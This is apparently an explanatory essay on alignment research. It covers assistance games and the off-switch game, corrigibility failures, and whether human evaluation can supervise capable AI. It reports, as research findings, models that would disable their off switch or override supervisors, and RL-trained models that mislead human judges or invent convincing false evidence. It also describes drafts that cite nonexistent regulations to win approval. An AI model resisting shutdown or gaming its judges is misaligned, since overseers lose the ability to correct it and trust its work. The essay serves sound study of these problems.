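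*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains two models against each other. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic learns to distinguish the policy's answers from the expert's, and the policy earns reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. Both learn to reason through RL, and the method needs neither an automatic check nor examples of expert reasoning. The paper reports that strong reasoning emerged from the demonstrations alone. It also describes a 2025 finding by Sun and van der Schaar that a classifier trained by IRL on expert demonstrations was an effective reward model for picking the best of several answers.

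A simple version of the contest shows what the policy is learning. Let E(y) be the probability that an expert gives answer y, and π(y) the probability that the policy does. If the critic sees equal numbers of both, the best it can do is to give odds of E(y)/π(y) that y came from an expert. If the policy's reward is the logarithm of those odds, its average reward is

Σ π(y) log(E(y)/π(y)) = −KL(π‖E).

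This is highest, at zero, when the policy matches the expert exactly. The critic then gives even odds that any answer came from the expert or the policy, so its scores give the policy nothing more to optimize. In this form, IRL is a better way to imitate, and it doesn't have to account for human errors because it copies them too.

The contest still differs usefully from behavioural cloning. The policy trains on its own answers, so it can learn from its mistakes without an expert to correct them. Cloning minimises the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(E‖π), which heavily penalises a model for missing anything an expert might write, whereas the contest penalises it for writing what no expert would. A real critic is also a neural network with weaknesses, so the policy might learn to get high scores from it by copying an expert's tone or formatting rather than the substance.

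R-AIRL, a method from Fanconi and colleagues, uses the expert's written reasoning as well as the answer, and infers a reward for the steps in that reasoning. Developers can then train a model with this reward instead of having it copy the expert's steps. If Alice wrote down her thoughts at the poker table, a method like this could use evidence that her bet alone doesn't provide. It would still rely on her having written down what she was really thinking.

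## Assistants that remain uncertain about what people want

In most uses of IRL, a machine infers a fixed reward from people's behaviour and then maximises it. If the reward is wrong, this procedure gives the machine no reason to stop when somebody objects. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed that the machine should keep learning about the person's goal while it acts.

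### The assistance game

They modelled the person and the machine as two players on the same side, in what researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both players see the situation s and each other's actions. The person also knows θ, a description of what she wants, while the machine starts with only a probability for each possible θ. At every step, both receive the same reward,

R(s, person's action, machine's action; θ),

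and the best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total.

In the game, the robot's objective is always to get as much reward as possible for the person, whatever her goal turns out to be. If she makes coffee every morning, the robot should infer that she wants coffee and help her get it, not start wanting coffee for itself.

IRL also usually assumes that people act as if nobody were watching. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it, because the robot never sees where the spare coffee is or what to do about a pot left on the heat. In an assistance game, the robot's later help counts towards the reward they share, so the person gains from explaining these things and the robot gains from asking what a button does. Designers therefore don't have to reward teaching or asking separately.

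The best way to demonstrate a task can differ from the best way to do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person who makes two office supplies, after which a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 each of two kinds. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and on her own she would make two of them, for a reward of 1.02. A robot using IRL would then infer that she prefers staples and make 90, which adds 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but a robot that interprets this as a sign that she values them almost equally makes 50 of each, which adds 50.

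Stuart Russell, one of the paper's co-authors, later summed up the approach in three principles in his book *Human Compatible* (2019):

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the same researchers, uses this model to study whether a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine has a plan and can carry it out without asking, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

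Suppose the letter program plans to send a new form of apology to every customer with a late parcel. It calculates that the plan is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.

A faultless supervisor would allow the plan if it was good and stop it if it was bad, so waiting for her is worth

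0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The program therefore waits, although it is fairly confident in its plan. But if the supervisor decides wrongly 30% of the time, she blocks many good plans and allows some bad ones. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.3 × (−20) = 5.7,

and the program sends the letters without her approval. The break-even point is an error rate of about 18%.

Waiting helps only because the supervisor's decision depends on whether the plan is good. If a power cut stopped the program 30% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 7 = 4.9, and the program would do better to protect itself from power cuts. Waiting also doesn't help if the program is certain about the plan's value, because the supervisor can't tell it anything new.

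Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for the case in which the machine's estimate of the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

σ² · S − |μ| · C.

S measures how sharply the person's chance of allowing the plan rises with the plan's value, and C is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is large if the machine is uncertain and the person chooses well. The second term is the machine's expected loss if she overruled it at random.

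A fixed error rate of 30% is rather harsh, since people are usually more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assumed that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If the supervisor allows the good plan 88% of the time and stops the bad one 98% of the time, waiting is worth about 7.9, and the program waits. But a machine should not always defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

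In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended the analysis to a machine that receives a series of orders and learns about the person's goal from them. They proved that always obeying is the best policy only if the person never makes a mistake. Otherwise, a machine with a correct model of the person can do better by acting on its best estimate of her goal, which sometimes means disobeying her. The more mistakes she makes, the more the machine can eventually gain by acting on its own estimate, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

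### What happens as the machine learns

A machine that keeps learning becomes less uncertain, so it has less reason to wait. The table shows how this affects the letter program as it becomes more confident that its plan is good.

| Chance that the plan is bad | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a faultless supervisor | Highest error rate at which the program waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
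| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Critics object that an assistant that defers because it is uncertain will defer only temporarily. An advanced machine that had read everything people have written might consider itself almost certain of their goals, and would then ignore any supervisor who made occasional mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if the machine has other sources of information about the goal, it may have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn more, and only then decide whether to go ahead.

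Milli, Russell and colleagues found the same decline in simulations, where the machine ended up obeying only correct orders. They regard this as a benefit if the machine's model is correct, because it then ignores only mistaken orders. Uncertainty may also last longer than the objection assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine that knew a person's preferences exactly could still lack a fact about the world that she knows, and so choose a plan that she can see would be disastrous. *Vision* (2026), a paper about assistants that offer help unprompted, suggests that an assistant's uncertainty should rise again when the user's preferences shift or she enters an unfamiliar situation.

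Designers could keep the machine artificially uncertain, but this makes it less useful. In the off-switch game, the machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the machine has more plans to choose between.

These replies are convincing if the machine has learned the right goal, but people mainly need an off switch for when it has confidently learned the wrong one.

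### When the machine's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined such cases. In one of his games, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. A person who knows the risky action's value advises the machine. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign instead of a minus in the reward formula, in which case the machine calculates +54 instead of −50.

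The faulty machine rates the risky action as better whatever the person's goal is, so it treats any advice against that action as a mistake. In 5% of all cases, the machine is faulty and the risky action is harmful. These cases lower the overall average by 2.5 points, while the other 95% can raise it by at most 1.9. The person would therefore be better off without the machine, and an off switch that the machine can ignore doesn't help.

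If engineers instead make the machine always obey the switch, the person can recommend the safe action and press the switch if the machine ignores her. The expected value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But a faulty machine might find a way to avoid situations in which the switch works. Rewarding it heavily for shutting down would make even a correct machine shut down immediately. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch leaves the machine slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings a slight benefit, such as spare parts.

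Milli and colleagues had already recognised that a machine with a wrong model can be less obedient than it should be. In their simulations, machines that left out some of the things the person cared about could do worse than machines that simply obeyed. Machines that also considered irrelevant things were more obedient and still learned the right goal, so the paper recommended giving machines richer models than seem necessary. It also suggested a trial period in which the machine obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain them. If it can't, the machine keeps obeying. A trial of ten orders improved the results of machines with incomplete models and did not worsen the results of the others.

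Carey replied that the check can fail if the machine's model of its own actions is wrong. Suppose the letter program records both "send" and "delete" as "close the draft". During the trial, the supervisor always deletes a certain kind of letter. The program correctly predicts "close" every time, passes the check, and then closes those drafts by sending them.

Carey's games show that these failures are possible, not that they are common, and he chose the numbers to make them severe. But his main point seems right. An off switch is meant for when something else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on a correct prior, a correct reward formula and a correct list of actions. He recommended a small, separate shutdown module with code that engineers could verify, in a machine with no incentive to remove it. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system as a player in an assistance game, but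 did not design one.

A prior can also cause trouble without a programming error. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. The next block can go on top or at the side if the shape is an L, but it has to go at the side for the other shape. Suppose the robot starts 70% confident that the person wants the L, but she wants the other shape and puts her block at the side. A robot using IRL expects this move every time from someone building the other shape and half the time from someone building the L. Its probability for the other shape rises from 30% to only 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35), or 46%, so it completes the L. A block on top would convince the robot that she wants the L, so she has no move that would get her the shape she wants.

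To solve this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot treat the person's move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the L would put the block on top to avoid confusion, so a person who puts it at the side must want the other shape. They proved that in a limited class of games, this reasoning identifies the goal in one step, whatever the robot initially believed. It doesn't work if the true goal is missing from the robot's list of possible goals.

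### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very simple settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The pair gains a point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and loses one each time either does so incorrectly.

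Ordinary RL did badly because, early in training, the assistant mostly placed blocks in the wrong positions and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next actions. It uses these predictions to plan, with a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess.

The assistant needs many practice games, so it trains with a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses, in 18 sessions in total. Models that only maximised the reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. Cloned models predicted actions well but built too slowly, apparently because their errors accumulated. The best simulated person combined cloning with planning.

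Working with a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of each house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained by imitation, using a process modelled on the pre-training and supervised fine-tuning of language models, built about 3% and saved the person only about four actions.

Sixteen people then built houses alone, with each assistant, and with an expert human helper. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

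This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a very large number of goals. The comparison with imitation is less conclusive, because the imitation-trained assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise at length. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with RLHF, since it is hard to judge single actions such as a step to the left. The experiment also didn't test Carey's objection, because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses and the score measured exactly what the person was trying to build.

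Laidlaw and colleagues only outline how the method could train language models. One model would play a user with a task hidden from the assistant, and a second model that knew the task would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then get no reward for fooling the user, though it might still get some by fooling the judge.

### When a language model should ask

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied assistance games to existing language models without further training. In their method, REVOIR, a model lists and weighs the things a user might mean, predicts possible answers to a clarifying question, and estimates how much those answers would improve its next action. It asks the question only if the improvement is worth the user's time. By contrast, imitators that ask for help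 whenever their models of a person disagree may ask even when the disagreement makes no difference to the result.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that a customer wants a replacement and a 40% chance that she wants a refund. The right offer is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing, so offering a replacement is worth 6 on average. If the time she spends answering a question takes away 1 point, asking is worth 9, so the program should ask. But if she can correct a wrong offer and lose only 2 points, offering a replacement is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, so the program should make that offer without asking.

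On household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than a method that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as they reasoned more, so more reasoning alone doesn't make a model better at recognising when to ask. Language models played the users, and real people may give less helpful answers.

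### Helping without inferring a goal

Another approach does not need a correct list of goals. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase a person's control over their surroundings, which they call empowerment. Such an assistant might clear a path without guessing where the person is going. Du and colleagues report that this works in some cases where inferring the goal fails because the goal is ambiguous or missing from the list. Because empowerment is hard to calculate, they used an approximation that takes less computation.

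*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) refines the objective so that the assistant helps people reach the situations they want rather than every possible situation. Its assistants helped in simulated tests based on the cooking game Overcooked and on a grid with obstacles.

An assistant that keeps a person's options open doesn't need a prior over her goals, so a wrong prior can't mislead it. But it could still misjudge what she can do, and many useful tasks involve closing off options. For example, a customer who wants a refund would rather have the money than a letter explaining every remedy available to her.

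## Whether judging an answer is easier than producing it

An assistant can learn from a person's corrections only if the person notices that something is wrong. RLHF also depends on people noticing errors. Many researchers expect human feedback to keep working as machines improve, because "evaluation is easier than generation". Jan Leike called this a very general principle in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a 2023 talk from his time at OpenAI. But people use the phrase for several different claims, and some have much better support than others.

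### Four claims in one slogan

1. Checking a piece of work costs less than producing it.
2. A judge is usually right about ordinary work, by someone who was simply trying to do the job.
3. A judge is also right about work that somebody selected because it pleases the judge.
4. If the judge is wrong, the truth comes out later, while there is still time to correct the mistake.

A forty-page answer to a regulator can take weeks to write, but a supervisor can read and check it in an afternoon. If an honest accountant wrote it, approving it is probably the right decision. But if a program wrote 500 versions and submitted the one most likely to win approval, any serious error left in it is likely to be one the supervisor overlooks, and the regulator might find it next month or nobody might find it for ten years.

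A judge's high accuracy on ordinary work can also be weak evidence of skill. If 95% of the accountant's reports are sound, a supervisor who approves every report without reading it is right 95% of the time. Her approval would be useless for training, which requires a judge who can tell good work from bad.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How far these claims hold depends on the task. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute use a scale from crisp to fuzzy that Leike proposed in 2024. A crisp task has clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. The paper separately defines a task as hard to supervise if human judgement of the output is systematically wrong.

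Proving a theorem in a formal language is as crisp as a task can be, because a proof checker accepts or rejects every step. Programming is nearly as crisp if someone has specified exactly what the program should do, but no test suite can fully check that customers will find it pleasant to use. Essay writing is fuzzy, but Bowkis and colleagues count writing as easy to supervise because readers can reliably recognise good writing without being able to define it.

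Choosing a refrigerator is also a fuzzy task, and nearly all the difficulty is in judging the options. A buyer can judge the shelves in the shop, but not how often the motor will fail in its eighth year, and she probably couldn't write down a formula for the best refrigerator. If she could, she would only have to apply it to every model on sale.

A research plan is both fuzzy and hard to supervise. Experts disagree about which plans are promising, and whole fields have been wrong for decades. Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves.

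*Benchmarking Real Work* distinguishes two reasons why a task can be fuzzy. The goal may be unclear, or it may be clear but hard to check. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a way to measure something close to the first. If X is the prompt and Y is the output that the user wants, the highest reliability any model can achieve is

I(X; Y) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. Suppose there are 10 bits of uncertainty about the reply a customer wants, and her letter removes 7. The ceiling is then 70%. Her account records might remove another 2 bits and raise it to 90%. If the last bit depends on taste, no further information can remove it.

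This ceiling applies to producing one particular output, so a low ceiling doesn't make a task hard to judge. A customer who would be happy with any of fifty replies can easily recognise a good one, even if nobody could have predicted which she would receive. Majumdar allows for multiple acceptable answers in code by treating programs that pass the same tests as equivalent.

### The argument from ease of evaluation

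Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, proposed building an AI that does alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people want, while people concentrate on checking the results. The argument for relying on evaluation in this way has three steps:

1. People can recognise good work that they could not have done themselves.
2. Their feedback therefore stays useful as AI systems become more capable than they are.
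3. Training on that feedback therefore produces systems that do good work.

Leike used everyday examples to argue that recognizing good work is easier than producing it. Sports fans can see who is playing well, and buyers can compare smartphones that they could never build. Companies spend a small fraction of the time evaluating employees that the employees spend working. He also cited an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions.

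The 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have agreed 62.5% of the time. At 77% agreement and the same acceptance rate, each committee would reject about 46% of the papers that the other accepted. The reviewers could clearly detect some differences in quality, but they were far from reliable, and both committees could be wrong about a paper even when they agreed.

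Leike acknowledged that judging an answer isn't always easier than producing it. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell whether a pill contains what the label claims without laboratory equipment, and poor products are common. Signing your name is also easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Critics add that much of expertise is knowing what to ask. A company with no programmers might check that a new program works, but not think to ask whether anyone will be able to modify it later.

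In his talk, Leike said that AI progress does not raise the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate without help. He expected RLHF to start failing when AI systems passed that level of difficulty, and he hoped that AI assistance would help people judge harder work.

In everyday life, people also often judge things by trying them out. A reviewer can run a program to see what it does, unless she suspects it contains malicious code. Leike thought it might then be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find a hidden flaw. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about alignment research. In most fields, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but a mistaken assurance that an AI is safe could lead a company to release it before anyone discovers the error.

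The argument is weakest where it assumes that useful feedback leads to good work, because training selects outputs that please the judge. A forum discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier version of Leike's proposal, includes the objection that rewarding plans that look promising to a reviewer also rewards plans that fool the reviewer.

Some critics support this with a counting argument. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible ten-page plans would convince a careful reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work. A system that chose at random among the convincing plans would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of picking one that works. The numbers are invented, but the argument depends only on convincing plans far outnumbering working ones.

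Defenders reply that the counting argument would also make human researchers hopeless, since most of the convincing plans a person could write are wrong too. People do better because they try to work out what is true and write it down, rather than choosing at random among convincing documents. Whether training makes an AI do the same depends partly on whether it is easier to do good work or to fool the reviewer. Defenders expect fooling the reviewer to be easier when reviews are short, and good work to become easier when reviews are long and other well-informed critics take part. I don't think the counting argument settles whether training will make an AI try to work out what is true.

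### The appeal to NP

Leike also appealed to computer science. Suppose a customer sends one payment for some of her 40 unpaid invoices without saying which. Anyone can check a proposed answer by adding up those invoices and comparing the total with the payment. Finding the answer by trial and error could mean testing more than a trillion (2⁴⁰) combinations, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every problem of this kind.

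Roughly, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe P and NP are different, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, many problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find.

Sceptics reply that NP, by definition, contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The belief that P and NP differ therefore supports the much weaker claim that some of these problems are harder to solve than to check. It leaves open how many useful tasks are easy to check.

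The everyday examples may reflect a similar selection bias. People hold competitions in games that spectators can follow, and prefer to outsource work they can judge. *Benchmarking Real Work* finds the same bias in tests of AI systems, which contain too few fuzzy tasks because such tasks are hard to grade.

### A program that halts

The sceptics give an example in which judging an answer is harder than producing it. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints the number 1, but no method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

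Defenders answer that a customer doesn't have to accept an arbitrary program. Suppose a supplier sends one that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Nobody knows whether such a number exists, so the customer can send the program back and ask for a clearer one. A supplier who deliberately builds a program that stops can also supply a proof that it does, which the customer then only has to check. For a program that counts from 1 to 1,000, the proof is that the counter rises by one each time and the program ends at 1,000.

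A more general argument supports this reply. Anyone who can solve a yes-or-no problem can check somebody else's answer by solving the problem themselves, so for that person checking never has to be harder than solving. But this doesn't help a supervisor who couldn't have solved the problem, which is the case that matters for advanced AI.

Asking for a proof works well when a task is precisely defined, but nobody knows what would count as a proof that a research plan is wise. Informal checking can fail even in mathematics. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake.

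Deception makes checking harder still. To approve a program as secure, a reviewer has to rule out every possible attack, while a dishonest supplier only has to hide one flaw. People who think judging is easier note that a flaw is much easier to confirm once someone has demonstrated it, for instance by carrying out the attack, and that another AI could do this. Sceptics reply that if some flaws were too subtle for people to recognise even then, we would mostly not know about them, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence against them. The first group suggests looking instead for flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm. They have found that entries in a contest for deceptive code are fairly easy to understand once someone explains the trick.

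### Whether alignment research resembles mathematics

Leike claimed that alignment research, too, is easier to judge than to do. Critics accept that judging is easier in mathematics and much of physics, but attribute this to the precise concepts in those fields. A mathematician can check whether a function is continuous by using a definition, but alignment researchers have no comparable definition of an honest AI, so a reviewer has to judge the concepts as well as the results.

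Defenders reply that people can recognise a good definition much more easily than invent one. They place alignment research somewhere between mathematics and fields that rest on complicated judgements, and expect some parts to be easier to judge than others.

The two sides also disagree about cryptography. Critics argue that most of the work behind AES, a widely used encryption standard, went into learning which attacks a good cipher has to resist. Designing the cipher then took comparatively little effort, and nobody has yet proved it secure. Defenders answer that recognising a good cipher, or a good attack on one, is easier than inventing it. Both could be right, because the comparison depends on whether we count the effort of learning how to judge. In alignment research, most of that work still has to be done.

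Leike added that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, human researchers would be in trouble too, because someone who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else and every developer would have to rediscover it. But people accept each other's research partly because they trust the researcher to be making an honest effort. A human colleague's errors are mostly honest mistakes, not errors selected for being hard to notice. The success of human research is therefore evidence that people can judge each other's work, but much weaker evidence that they can judge the work of an AI trained to win approval.

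Bowkis and colleagues add that combining many results into one verdict is also difficult. Suppose ten studies find no sign that an AI is deceptive, and each would miss a deceptive AI one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all ten would miss it only once in 10 billion cases. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a 5% chance that it is false and makes them worthless, the chance that they all miss a deceptive AI is slightly over 5%. A reviewer could check every study, find no mistakes, and still be far too confident in the combined result.

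In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike concedes that fuzzy tasks such as applying research taste may limit how much of this work AI can take over.

### Measuring the gap

To measure how well people judge, researchers need to know the right answer, which is difficult on tasks people can't judge. In his talk, Leike recommended taking a real answer, inserting a subtle flaw, and showing each judge only one of the two versions. The researchers then know what the judge should find. An audience member objected that judges might learn to recognise altered text instead of the flaw.

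Saunders and colleagues ran a related test at OpenAI in 2022, using models that wrote critiques of summaries. According to Leike's 2022 essay, people found 50% more flaws with the critiques than without them, although the model was not better than people at the task. The researchers also compared how well the model could detect a flawed answer with how well it could describe the flaw to people. The gap was small, which suggests that the model's critiques covered most of what it could detect, but the gap did not shrink as models got larger.

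*The Generative AI Paradox* (West and colleagues, 2023) found that models often matched or beat people at producing text and images, but did worse than people at choosing the right answer from several options and at answering questions about what they had produced. The models' advantage over people was smaller, or absent, when they had to judge, but this doesn't show that judging was harder for them than producing. The models tested are now well out of date.

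*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that AI systems carry out by typing commands into a computer. When the researchers pooled attempts from every system on the public leaderboard, at least one attempt succeeded on 98.9% of the tasks, so a perfect judge could have reached that score by choosing among them. The paper's method, in which a language model compares attempts, scored 86.5%, though possibly from a different pool of attempts.

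The judging model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also compared pairs of attempts in which one had succeeded and the other had failed. Guessing would pick the successful attempt 50% of the time. The model picked it 73.1% of the time with the coarsest scoring, 77.5% with the finest, and 78.3% when three separate criteria were combined.

Accuracy on pairs can overstate how well a judge would pick a good answer from many. If a judge's scores for good and bad attempts follow normal distributions with the same spread, and it ranks 77.5% of pairs correctly, it would pick the only success among ten attempts about 36% of the time. That is much better than the 10% expected from guessing, but the judge would still usually choose a failure.

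In one pair, the judging model responded to a difference in how the two systems tested their work. The task was to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. The successful system waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs, while the other tested its version on a new database it had created. However, none of the attempts came from a system trained on the judge's scores, so the results don't show how well the judge would assess one that was. Such a system might learn to look thorough without being thorough.

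### Why a simple judge could make RL worthwhile

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) uses the gap in difficulty between judging an answer and producing one to explain why RL often works better than fitting a model directly to data. RL's advantage is surprising because the reward model in RLHF can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and the policy's own replies add none. Fitting the policy directly to those comparisons should therefore work at least as well.

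Direct fitting reverses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, so that every policy π implies a reward,

r(y) = b log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π₀ is again the starting policy and b the weight of the penalty. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each choice that people made, and training adjusts π to make those choices as probable as possible.

If every reward model under consideration corresponds to exactly one available policy, fitting a policy directly to the comparisons has the same solution as fitting a reward model and then running RL. The best-fitting reward model is the one implied by the best-fitting policy, and RL turns it back into that policy. RL would therefore have no advantage if computing power were unlimited.

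Swamy and colleagues found the most support for the idea that a good judge is often simpler than a good policy, and so takes less data to learn. RL then uses computation to search for a policy that the judge scores highly. In the invoice example, a judge only has to learn that the chosen invoices must add up to the payment, while a policy fitted directly to the data has to learn how to find those invoices. The number of examples needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidate judges or policies. If there are 2²⁰ possible judges and 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible policies, learning the policy directly could take about 100 times as many examples as learning the judge.

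One experiment on this question trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Training on new summaries scored by a reward model worked better than fitting the models directly to the comparisons used to train the reward model. The advantage disappeared for two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge. It also disappeared when the score measured overlap with a reference summary, because a judge then has to know roughly what the reference contains.

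This explanation depends on how easily a model can learn to predict approval, whether or not it is deserved. If a supervisor tends to approve confident letters, a reward model can learn this preference from relatively few comparisons, and RL will then train the model to write confident letters.

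## What happens when a fallible judge sets the reward

Suppose 1% of the letter program's drafts for a difficult kind of complaint are correct. The supervisor accepts every correct draft and 2% of the wrong ones, so she makes the right decision about 98% of the time. But out of 10,000 drafts, she accepts 100 correct ones and 198 wrong ones, so only about a third of the drafts she accepts are correct.

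In general, if a share p of outputs is correct and a judge accepts all of those plus a share f of the wrong ones, the correct share of what the judge accepts is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The share of accepted drafts that are correct depends heavily on how hard the task is. If the supervisor accepts 2% of wrong drafts (f = 2%), 98% of accepted drafts are correct when the program gets half of its drafts right, but only 0.5% are correct when it gets one in 10,000 right. If the program gets 1% of its drafts right (p = 1%), the supervisor can accept only about one in every 900 wrong drafts for 90% of accepted drafts to be correct. A supervisor who is reliable enough for easy tasks can therefore reward mostly wrong drafts on hard ones.

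### Why training can make undetected errors more common

Training on these verdicts can still improve the program. If all accepted drafts earn the same reward, RL with a KL penalty multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. With a weak penalty, an ideally optimised program would write correct letters about a third of the time, which is much better than 1%. But nearly all its other letters would be wrong in ways the supervisor doesn't notice.

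Real training can do worse than this ideal. RL can strengthen only what the program tries, so it favours whichever accepted outputs are easiest to find. A correct draft may need a different calculation for each customer, while a single habit, such as citing a regulation that doesn't exist, might get wrong drafts approved for all of them. Without a penalty, a program with this habit scores as well as one that is always right, and the habit is much easier to learn.

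The 2% error rate also becomes unreliable, because it was an average over the wrong drafts that the program wrote before training. If the supervisor always believes an invented regulation, and the program learns to put one in every wrong draft, she will accept all of its wrong drafts. Bowkis and colleagues similarly expect that when AI trained on human approval does research, the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

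In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured what happens when language models are optimised against imperfect reward models. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained other reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against those. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the score being optimised kept rising. When they picked the best of many samples, the large model's score roughly followed d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. No people judged the outputs, so the experiment doesn't show whether optimisation against a reward model would also fool a human reader.

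### Human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In one, a model answered a two-option question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own tests.

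The researchers compared each model before and after RL. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward was 1 for passing the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests. Correctness barely improved with any of the three rewards.

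| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate, before and after RL | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The judges worked at least as hard as before. Those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the later ones and wrote slightly more tests. But the wrong programs had become harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. When answering questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often.

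The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* later found serious problems in the code. The reward models for the question task never saw the passage, so they could not tell whether an answer was right. The model being trained saw only a short extract, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to work out the answer. It could therefore earn more reward by sounding convincing, but hardly any more by being correct.

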